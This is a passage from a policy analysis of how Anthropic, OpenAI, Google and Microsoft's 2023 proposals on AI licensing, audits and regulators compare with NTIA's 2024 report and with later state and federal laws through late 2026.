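Supporters of regulation shared some of these worries. Conner and colleagues quoted a warning from the AI Now Institute that relying on audits could further entrench the industry's power. They concluded that the government needed stronger powers. To limit regulatory capture, they suggested that Congress ban some practices outright and set broad principles for the rest, so companies would have less to gain from lobbying the regulator.

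### Limiting licences to a few very large training runs

Hammond thought the government should reserve its strictest measures, such as licences and external audits, for the most powerful systems, especially those not yet built. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million and GPT-4 at more than $100 million, and predicted that doubling performance again would cost 10 to 100 times as much. Training such a model would therefore cost at least $1 billion, and a $5 million licence would add little to that.

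He suggested setting the threshold at the computing power needed to match GPT-4 on a broad set of benchmarks. Companies able to exceed it would have to disclose their plans to do so, and submit to outside audits of whether the model behaved as intended and how well they protected it. These duties are lighter than a licence, since he did not say that companies would have to wait for permission.

The limit answers the objection about ordinary start-ups, because a company building a customer-service tool on someone else's model would not need a licence. It is less convincing for a company about to become a serious rival to the largest developers. That company would cross the threshold just as it became a threat, and would face a licensing process that the largest developers had already been through and perhaps helped to design.

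The regulator would also have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, so the duty would spread to smaller companies and no longer fall on only a few. By 2026, many developers, including makers of open models, had overtaken GPT-4, so a threshold tied to its performance would have covered far more than a handful of companies.

Hammond wrote that compute thresholds would eventually stop being useful, and recommended a framework that officials would plan to replace. Planning for replacement is sensible for a reporting duty but riskier for a licensing agency, because a company that has paid for a licence has a reason to defend the licensing system after it stops working.

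A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to check its claims, but it does not make the rule bad. Microsoft stood to gain from licensing and Google from avoiding it, but a legislator cannot tell from either fact whether an agency could detect a dangerous model. The interest matters more when a company supplies facts that outsiders cannot verify, such as what a test costs, or proposes details that would decide who pays. Several groups that sell no models also wanted a new regulator, which helps to separate the idea from the companies' motives.

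### The gaps between existing agencies

One of these groups was Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy organisation. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2023) praised existing agencies' work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, had confirmed that lenders must explain a refusal of credit even when an algorithm made the decision. Garcia thought agencies could judge risks better by drawing on their experience in a field than by applying a general rule. But he considered AI too important and technically complex for "disjointed regulatory efforts".

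The main gap in Google's plan, described earlier, is that no sector regulator has authority over a general-purpose model before it has a use. Some harms also fall outside every sector after release. Civil rights law may protect someone unfairly refused a mortgage by an algorithm, but Conner and colleagues pointed out that no clear statute protects the democratic process or human autonomy from AI. If a popular chatbot gradually pushed its users towards one political party, it would be unclear which agency should investigate.

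They also noticed that developers and the businesses building on their models could each blame the other. OpenAI's safety guidance for those businesses was only 687 words long, and the businesses had little influence over the underlying model. An agency that oversees only banks might have no power to question the developer of a model that banks use.

### Combining a central body with sector regulators

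Garcia proposed keeping the sector regulators and adding a central one with power to make and enforce rules for AI. Congress could create a new agency for this or greatly expand an existing one. The central regulator would build up technical expertise, look for gaps in the law, set standards for the government's own AI and represent the country in international talks. In Google's hub-and-spoke plan, by contrast, the hub was NIST, which could only advise.

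Garcia said that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would warmly welcome such a regulator. His evidence about Google was a blog post in which Kent Walker called for "sound government policies", which is not a request for a new agency. Google's comment to NTIA opposed creating one.

Conner and colleagues similarly proposed that one body continuously assess AI risks and rate them low, moderate, high or unacceptable. Other agencies would use its guidelines. The same technology could be high-risk in hiring and low-risk elsewhere. They were open to creating a new agency or expanding existing ones, as long as any new powers supplemented those of the sector regulators and the Federal Trade Commission.

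This combination covers the gaps better than either approach alone, but the agencies would need a clear division of work. Suppose a bank's chatbot discriminates because of a fault in its underlying model. The banking regulator could order the bank to stop using the chatbot, and the central body could make the developer fix the fault for every customer. Garcia wanted whoever caused the problem to be liable, though he admitted that the responsible party can be hard to identify. Without a rule for such cases, the two agencies might give conflicting orders or each wait for the other to act.

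A central regulator could start without requiring licences. It could collect reports, develop tests and inspect the largest developers, and Congress could give it the power to refuse models once the tests were good enough to justify refusals.

### No federal licence by late 2026

The United States still had no federal licence for building or releasing AI models in late 2026. President Trump's main order on the subject, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, expressly disclaims any authority to create one and rules out preclearance and permits, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

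The order instead set up voluntary testing before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They would also set the level at which a model became a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

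Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but significant for the institutions it creates. The government now has a process for examining models before release, which developers can decline for now but a later law could make compulsory. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, criticised what the order still allowed companies to release.

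The tests are also difficult for outsiders to judge. The White House finalised them in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

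The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It recommends adding assessors from government-funded research centres because these do not depend on developers for money. A licensing agency would face the same problem with higher stakes, because its mistakes could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one onto it.

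NIST's AI centre, CAISI, also tests models before release by agreement with their developers, but cannot block their release. The centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), works with companies on new tests too. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

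The centre is poorly placed to become a licensing agency. ABC News reported in November that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. Anthropic's share of its evaluation plan with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, or 20 times the centre's budget. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

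Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Outsiders cannot check tests whose results the centre keeps private, even if nobody interferes with them.

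Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block is the closest of the proposals to a licence, though not necessarily the same thing. Under a licence, developers would have to wait for approval, so an agency with too few staff to examine a model in time would delay its release. If the government had only a power to block, the developer could release the model unless the government objected, even if the agency had not finished examining it.

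A House bill from July, sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could limit the damage from a model on a company's own servers, but could not recall copies already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill from July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is closer to Hammond's proposal for outside audits of the largest developers than to the licences that Altman and Smith wanted.

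## What NTIA concluded from the comments

NTIA published its conclusions on 27 March 2024, more than nine months after the comment period closed. It said the government should build up central expertise on AI, in either existing agencies or new ones, but did not settle whether AI needed a new regulator. It was clearer that federal agencies should require independent evaluations of some high-risk AI, a position closer to Anthropic's than to the trade associations', though it gave the agencies a lot of discretion over when to require them.

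About 47% of the individuals who commented, or nearly 600 people, objected that companies were training AI on copyrighted work without permission, payment or credit. This was the most common complaint from individuals, but it had little influence on NTIA's conclusions. Goodman left the subject to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which were already studying it.

### Accountability as a chain

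NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) describes accountability as a chain with three links. Developers and deployers first provide information through documentation, disclosures and access to their systems. Evaluators use this information to audit or red-team the systems. Regulators, courts and customers then act on what the evaluators find.

Suppose a company claims that its hiring tool is equally accurate for applicants of all ages. The company gives an auditor its test data, and the auditor finds that the tool misjudges 12% of applicants over 50 and 5% of younger ones. The Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive, rejected applicants could sue, and employers could buy a different tool. The auditor needed the data to check the claim, and the company could ignore the audit if it didn't face these possible consequences.

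Some audits test a company's own claims. These audits can often give a yes-or-no answer, and consumer protection law already punishes false claims. But if a company claims very little, they have little to test. NTIA therefore wanted audits to apply outside criteria as well, regardless of what the company had claimed.

NTIA gave much less detail on the third link, what should happen to a developer whose model fails, than on how to produce evidence about a model. Goodman treats how liability for AI should work as largely beyond the report's scope, and expects courts, agencies and legislatures to work it out over time. NTIA proposed bringing together legal experts and affected communities to advise policymakers.

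### The eight recommendations

NTIA grouped its recommendations under guidance, support and regulation:

| Recommendation | What the federal government would do | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audits and auditors | Write guidelines for AI audits and the people who conduct them | Guidance |
| 2. Disclosure and access | Standardise disclosures, for example through model cards or labels like those on food | Guidance |
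| 3. Liability | Recommend how existing liability rules should apply to AI, and add to them if necessary | Guidance |
| 4. People and tools | Pay for test data, computing power, expert staff and outside red teaming | Support |
| 5. Research | Fund work on testing, on access for evaluators and on tracing where content came from | Support |
| 6. Independent evaluations | Require evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems as needed | Regulation |
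| 7. Central capacity | Build expertise that covers all sectors, and perhaps keep registries of high-risk uses, incidents and audits | Regulation |
| 8. Contracting | Require federal suppliers and grant recipients to manage their AI responsibly | Regulation |

The sixth recommendation matters most for the companies' proposals because it is the only one that would compel developers in general to have their models tested. NTIA said that agencies should "require as needed" independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk models and systems, using powers that some agencies already had and others might need to be given. Independent evaluation or certification should be compulsory "in some circumstances" for systems that pose a high risk to people's rights or safety. For some models and systems, it should take place before release, as it already does in some industries, and continue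 afterwards. Agencies might also have to require documentation and disclosure so that evaluators could do their work.

NTIA included models as well as finished systems, which partly closed the gap that Google's plan left for general-purpose models. But NTIA also said that agencies should judge risk by how people deploy and use a system. That is difficult to do for a model that nobody has deployed yet, and NTIA did not say which agency should do it.

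The qualifications also make the recommendation weaker than it first appears. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) left out "as needed" and wrote that agencies should require independent audits and inspections of high-risk AI. Axios described the recommendation in similar terms and reported Davidson's comment that "high risk" would mean different things in different sectors.

The full report is more cautious. *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, a law firm's article on Wiley Connect, quotes NTIA's admission that requiring audits of all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible because "the ecosystem for AI audits is still immature". On the scale used for the companies' proposals, the sixth recommendation is therefore conditional. It resembles Anthropic's plan to wait until there were enough outside red teamers and has the same weakness, because an agency that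 did not want to act could say that the auditors were not ready.

### Who should evaluate, and who should check the evaluators

Companies' internal assessments were more mature than independent ones, and Goodman considers them a good starting point because a company's own staff can see the relevant material. But she thinks they are unlikely to be enough. A company may judge its own product more leniently than an outsider would, and it often keeps the results private. BSA, the software industry association, warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they were forced to publish the results. NTIA favored having both kinds of evaluation, so that a company could be frank in its internal review and an outsider could check its conclusions.

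Goodman cites only two model developers on this point, IBM and Microsoft, both as supporters of self-assessment. IBM wanted every company that deploys AI to begin with a broad assessment of the harm the AI could do, and to keep detailed, auditable records for high-risk uses. The Alignment Research Center, which had tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI, wanted developers that audit themselves to be more open by announcing which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test for them and what they would do if they found them.

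Goodman says an independent auditor should check whether the system suits its purpose and performs as claimed, whether its risks are acceptable for everyone it affects, and whether its data are good enough. The auditor should also look at how the company runs itself, including whether someone with real authority who did not help build the system has reviewed it.

Goodman accepts that standards were lacking and that audits could be expensive for small businesses, but she argues that requiring evaluations "where warranted" would still deter false claims and encourage better evaluations. Commenters had suggested ways to reduce the cost, such as letting auditors put specific questions to a system instead of giving them all the underlying data. She cites divided views from the industry, with Anthropic supporting compulsory red teaming and OpenAI supporting voluntary commitments. BSA's position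 was in between. It wanted the law to require impact assessments from both developers and deployers, but not to require companies to publish them.

Goodman cites no model developer on how to certify auditors, although OpenAI had raised the problem of how to choose assessors. Many of her sources on the subject are organisations that provide audits or represent auditors, including PwC, the American Institute of CPAs and the nonprofit ForHumanity. ForHumanity wanted auditors to be liable if they gave false assurance that a system complied.

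Strict independence rules reduce the number of eligible auditors. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor's independence depends partly on what services it sold to the company in the previous 12 months, so a firm that advised a developer in March might be unable to audit it in September. With few qualified firms, the developer might have to pay more or wait longer. Looser rules would increase the supply of auditors but could make audits less reliable. Goodman hoped that new certification programmes would help, but suggested that the most important check might be for auditors to disclose their methods and goals.

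NTIA had asked in its notice what lessons financial auditing held for AI, and Goodman describes the American system. A private board writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission decides whether to recognise them. A second board, created by Congress in 2002, registers audit firms, inspects them and can punish them. One idea she drew from the comments was a similar board for AI auditors, which would train them, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. The eight recommendations do not include such a board, although the guidelines in the first recommendation could be a step towards one.

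### Whether NTIA sorted the companies fairly

Goodman writes that many commenters wanted mandatory accountability measures, while others thought voluntary commitments to independent evaluation "would suffice". In the footnotes, she lists Anthropic in the first group and OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Business Roundtable and the R Street Institute in the second.

This is only partly fair to OpenAI. The company did not ask for a law requiring tests of the models then in use, but it presented voluntary commitments as an interim step and did not say they would be enough. It also supported licensing for future models, which few others in that group would have accepted.

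In other footnotes of the same report, Goodman cites OpenAI among those who suggested extra scrutiny for highly capable models, because it had considered required risk assessments before deployment, and quotes its support for licences. "Considered" is accurate, since OpenAI wrote only that such assessments "could be required". The footnote on voluntary commitments therefore classifies OpenAI correctly for the models of 2023 but wrongly for the ones it expected to build next. A reader who saw only that footnote would conclude that OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce wanted the same thing.

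Goodman makes Anthropic's position seem firmer than it was. The footnote describes Anthropic as recommending mandatory adversarial testing before release, but omits its condition that good outside red teaming be available first. The two companies did differ, but both footnotes exaggerate the difference.

Microsoft appears in neither group, though it proposed some of the most extensive legal duties of any developer. Goodman cites Microsoft's licensing plan elsewhere. The "mandatory" group includes PwC, whose proposal would have let a company skip an audit if it disclosed that it had done so. The lists help readers find comments but are a poor guide to how much regulation each company would have accepted.

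### What happened to each company's proposals

The table compares the main proposals with NTIA's recommendations. A match does not prove that a company persuaded NTIA, because other commenters often asked for the same thing.

| Company | Adopted | Softened | Passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public funding for evaluations and outside red teaming | Compulsory outside red teaming before release | Registration of training runs; guidance on antitrust law |
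| OpenAI | System cards | Licences for future models | Enforcement through computing providers |
| Microsoft | Conditions for federal suppliers; a public registry of high-risk systems | Licences for models; a new agency | Licences for data centres; customer checks |
| Google | Model cards; rewards for finding flaws; clearer rules on liability | A central body that would only advise | A commitment not to create a single AI regulator |

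NTIA scaled back licensing more than any other proposal from the comments. Goodman reports that some commenters strongly supported licensing high-risk foundation models, or at least reviewing them closely before deployment. She also reports a concern that licences would protect established companies. NTIA concluded that certifying every AI system in advance would be impractical, and that regulators had to weigh proof of safety against easy entry to the market. It kept only compulsory certification in some cases, and the word "licence" does not appear in its eight recommendations.

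NTIA nevertheless accepted the principle behind licensing. Goodman writes that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems work as claimed and deserve trust. Licensing requires developers to prove this before release. NTIA would have applied that rule only to the models and systems that agencies selected.

The registry Anthropic proposed may have seemed less urgent by 2024, because Executive Order 14110 already required developers to report their largest training runs. Goodman mentioned such confidential reports as a possibility, but the registries NTIA recommended would cover high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. She also warned that non-disclosure agreements could limit what red teams told the public, a drawback of the agreements Anthropic had suggested for auditors.

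NTIA's recommendations matched Microsoft's proposals most clearly on federal contracts. Smith wanted suppliers of critical decision systems to attest that they followed NIST's framework. NTIA extended the idea to all government suppliers, contractors and grant recipients that use AI in the funded work, though it asked only for "sound" practices and did not make NIST's framework the sole test.

Like Google, NTIA favored combining sector regulators with a central source of expertise. But NTIA's central body might keep registries, certify systems and oversee disclosures as well as advise, which is closer to what Public Knowledge and the Center for American Progress had proposed.

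NTIA also gave Hugging Face part of what it wanted by endorsing better documentation of datasets and a registry of audits. But it made evaluators' access subject to intellectual property protections, whereas Hugging Face had said that trade secrecy should not prevent auditors from getting technical details.

OpenAI's short-term plan fared worst, because NTIA recommended that future federal policy should not "lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices".

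### How people reacted

Wiley Connect told companies that NTIA was calling for regulation as well as voluntary measures. The report had no immediate or direct effect on private companies, but the firm described it as a roadmap for agencies and advised developers to pay particular attention to possible auditing duties. That advice was sound in March 2024, although it depended on agencies following the report.

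The main objection was that NTIA had gone too far. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who said that the focus on regulation would not help the United States lead in adopting AI. She wanted companies to hire more developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". She also wanted policymakers to rely on voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. Audits do use money that could pay engineers, but NTIA wanted to require them only for high-risk systems, and the companies most likely to cause harm can ignore a voluntary framework.

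Communications Daily's *NTIA's Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of 'High-Risk' AI Systems* reports that Davidson thought a strong auditing system would take "years" to build and saw this as a reason to start soon. In the same article, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned against "pre-emptive" regulation. He said that as each regulator added slightly different rules, only companies above a certain size could afford the lawyers to follow them all. NTIA's plan was open to this criticism because it let each agency decide what to require.

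OpenAI's response is not very consistent with its placement in Goodman's footnote. David Robinson, the company's head of policy planning, spoke at an NTIA event at Yale Law School on the day the report came out. According to Communications Daily, he said that widespread foundation models need a regulatory framework, as nuclear reactors and household appliances do, and he wanted disclosure standards to come first. The article paraphrases him, so it is unclear whether he meant licences or something much lighter, but he was evidently not arguing that voluntary commitments would suffice.

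### After January 2025

NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and they relied partly on work that Executive Order 14110 assigned to NIST, including guidance on testing and auditing. President Trump revoked that order. NTIA had also wanted Congress to fund the new U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it continued to test models by agreement with their developers.

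The sixth recommendation has not become a general federal requirement. President Trump's order of June 2026 made testing before release voluntary, and the proposal for compulsory independent audits now depends on bills such as the FRONTIER Act. Independent evaluation has grown anyway, mostly through agreements between developers and groups such as METR and Apollo Research. This second link in NTIA's chain is much stronger than it was in 2024, but no federal agency is required to act if one of these groups finds that a model is dangerous.

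## Whether the companies backed these duties when laws were proposed

NTIA could recommend rules but not impose them, so a company could support a duty in its comment without being bound by it. Over the next three years, legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote some of the same duties into bills, and the companies had to decide whether to support those bills.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

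On 21 July 2023, less than six weeks after NTIA's deadline, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, the first of which is to internal and external red teaming. For every major public release of a new model within scope, the companies would draw on independent experts and test, among other things, whether the model could help with weapons, hack, or self-replicate, and whether it was biased. They would also publish the results of their safety tests, leaving out dangerous details.

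The companies did not promise a minimum amount of outside testing or set a pass mark, and they could choose their own testers. The commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear whether that frontier stayed at its July 2023 level or moved with each new release. If it moved, the commitments did not cover a new model that was less powerful than a rival's existing one, even if it was far more capable than GPT-4.

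The companies intended the voluntary commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and OpenAI had described a similar sequence to NTIA. The commitments included outside red teaming, which Anthropic had wanted the law to require. Google also agreed to outside red teaming, which it does not appear to have proposed in its comment. Microsoft added commitments of its own, including to prepare a safety plan before training any highly capable model and to support a licensing regime.

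The companies then wrote their own safety frameworks. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under these frameworks, each company would test new models for dangerous capabilities and strengthen its safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, much as Anthropic had proposed to NTIA. However, each company set its own thresholds and could change them.

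### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill to make such frameworks compulsory. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety and security protocol, including a procedure for testing whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From January 2026 it would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law.

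At first the bill provided only for an optional scheme to accredit auditors. In mid-2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended it to require audits from 2028 and to make developers get an accredited auditor's certificate before using or releasing a covered model. This was close to a licence issued by private auditors. The final version moved the start of audits to 2026 but no longer required a certificate to release a model.

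Anthropic did not support the bill at first. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered its support if legislators made a long list of changes. Under its proposal, developers would still have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability.

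Suppose a developer's protocol promised only a half-day test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's version, California could punish the developer for skipping the test or lying about the result, but could not require a better test. The developer would have a financial reason to promise a better test, because a court could hold the half-day test against it after an attack. But a catastrophe could cause far more damage than any company could pay for, which weakens that incentive.

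This was a retreat from Anthropic's position in 2023, when it had wanted the law to require outside red teaming once enough testers were available, and its chief executive had told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests. Its reason was that the field was too young for fixed rules. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy, but they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic had also warned NTIA against "static standards", but had still asked for a duty to test.

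Legislators adopted many of the changes and rejected many others. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It still had doubts about the audits, because a state agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, who would have to judge vague questions such as whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic thought that this, if done well, could produce clear standards and a working market for audits. It did not object to making audits compulsory, and it named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. It also suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years.

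On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener. It argued that rules for frontier models affected national security and should come from the federal government, which had the experts. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It said states could deal with narrower problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. OpenAI did not say whether audits were a good idea.

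OpenAI's preference for federal rules fits its 2023 position, since Altman had asked Congress, not the states, for a licensing agency. But the letter did not repeat that request. The three federal bills OpenAI said it supported would give congressional backing to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. None of those aims involves a licence or a compulsory test. One critic complained in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* that OpenAI had not named any provision it would reject in a federal law. Wiener replied that his bill asked large developers to do "what they've already committed to doing", according to TechYes' *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. That was fair about testing, but the developers had not committed to annual audits or agreed that the state's attorney general could sue them.

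LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that Google and Microsoft also opposed the bill in long letters to legislators. It quotes Google as warning that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A Reuters report in ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta, so the wording may not be Google's, but both outlets report that Google objected. Google's opposition fit its preference for sector regulators.

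Microsoft's opposition is harder to reconcile with what it said in 2023. The bill was less strict than the licensing regime Microsoft had promised to support, and it required data-centre operators to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, as Microsoft itself had proposed. Microsoft had envisaged a national agency, so it could have objected to a state scheme without contradicting itself, but LAist does not report its reasons.

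Opponents argued more generally that the bill would hurt start-ups, although its direct cost would have fallen on large companies because few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model. A coalition of trade groups made a better argument about open models in a document published by CCIA (2024), a technology industry association. The coalition objected that a developer could be liable for harm from a version of its model that somebody else had retrained. A company that feared this might stop releasing its models openly, which would hurt start-ups that built on them.

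Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

### Washington and Brussels in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration, which had just revoked Executive Order 14110, asked for comments on a national AI Action Plan. The companies could use their comments to propose federal rules, which OpenAI had said it preferred.

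OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers that worked with the federal government would be protected from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI did not repeat its 2023 proposal for licences. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and it still preferred to regulate uses through existing agencies. Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test models for national security risks. These requests were consistent with Anthropic's 2023 requests for public money and expertise, but it no longer asked for compulsory outside red teaming.

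The European Union's AI Act already placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers could sign to show how they would comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agreed to test models with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They could skip the independent testing if the model was similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they had searched early for suitable evaluators and found none.

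The second exception resembles Anthropic's condition that good outside red teaming be available. The European version is stricter because the duty already applies and the developer has to look for evaluators before it can claim that none exist. Signing the code is the closest that Google and Microsoft have come to accepting outside testing as part of a legal regime. It shows acceptance more than enthusiasm, since a company that refused would still have had to comply with the Act another way. When Google signed, it warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development and use of AI.

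### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and tell the state about serious incidents. An early version would also have required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns. A developer must still disclose how much it used outside evaluators, which resembles PwC's suggestion to NTIA that companies either show their audits or admit they had none.

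Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, the first large developer to do so. It preferred a federal law but said that AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The law is close to the alternative Anthropic proposed in July 2024. For example, developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had asked for in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. Anthropic's support for SB 53 was therefore consistent with its 2024 letters, but the law does not contain the main duty the company proposed in 2023.

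OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, before the bill passed. It asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or agreed to testing by the federal centre at NIST. The letter was less hostile than the one it wrote on SB 1047. A developer that signed the European code would have accepted outside evaluation, but one that chose federal testing could have satisfied California through an agreement it was free to end.

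New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state first passed an audit requirement, then dropped it during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. While the bill was before the governor, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version in December 2025, which Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed while repeating their calls for a federal law.

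Neither state ended up requiring an outside audit. Both companies supported the laws after the audit requirements had been removed, so their support is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted those requirements.

### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act follows the same template as the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls this the first such requirement for large frontier developers.

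OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill requiring AI safety audits while it was before the legislature, the Daily Herald reported. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. A trade organisation representing other AI companies opposed it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*, and Google did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

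Opponents of the Illinois bill raised the same problem that the companies had raised with NTIA. One legislator said nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments in May clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should cover, and postponed a deadline from 2027 to 2028, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Requests from Anthropic and others shaped these amendments. The bill still had a fixed date, unlike the open-ended delay Anthropic had proposed in 2023 because of the shortage of testers. TechNet, a trade association, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

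The audit is narrower than the outside red teaming Anthropic proposed to NTIA, because the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. Suppose a framework requires the company to run 50 simulated cyberattacks before each release and hold the model back if more than 20 succeed. An auditor can check whether the company ran all 50 and held the model back if required, but the company can pass even if the limit of 20 is far too high.

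The penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine could not exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. Even so, a developer that ignores its own framework now risks having an outside auditor report it in writing. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

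In 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warned senators that lax liability rules could let companies profit at society's expense. OpenAI later supported a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that this would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. It also separated the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

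The argument about competitors is plausible, and it also supports legislation, since a legal duty to pause would bind competitors too. Anthropic had proposed a similar duty to NTIA, so removing its self-imposed one is compatible with its 2023 position. But the removal also shows that a self-imposed duty gives little protection, because the company can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision in November 2026.

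### Federal law and state law in late 2026

Companies that object to state laws have often said they would accept a federal one. Congress had not passed one by December 2026, and politicians were still arguing over whether the federal government should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ban because it offered no federal standard in place of the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

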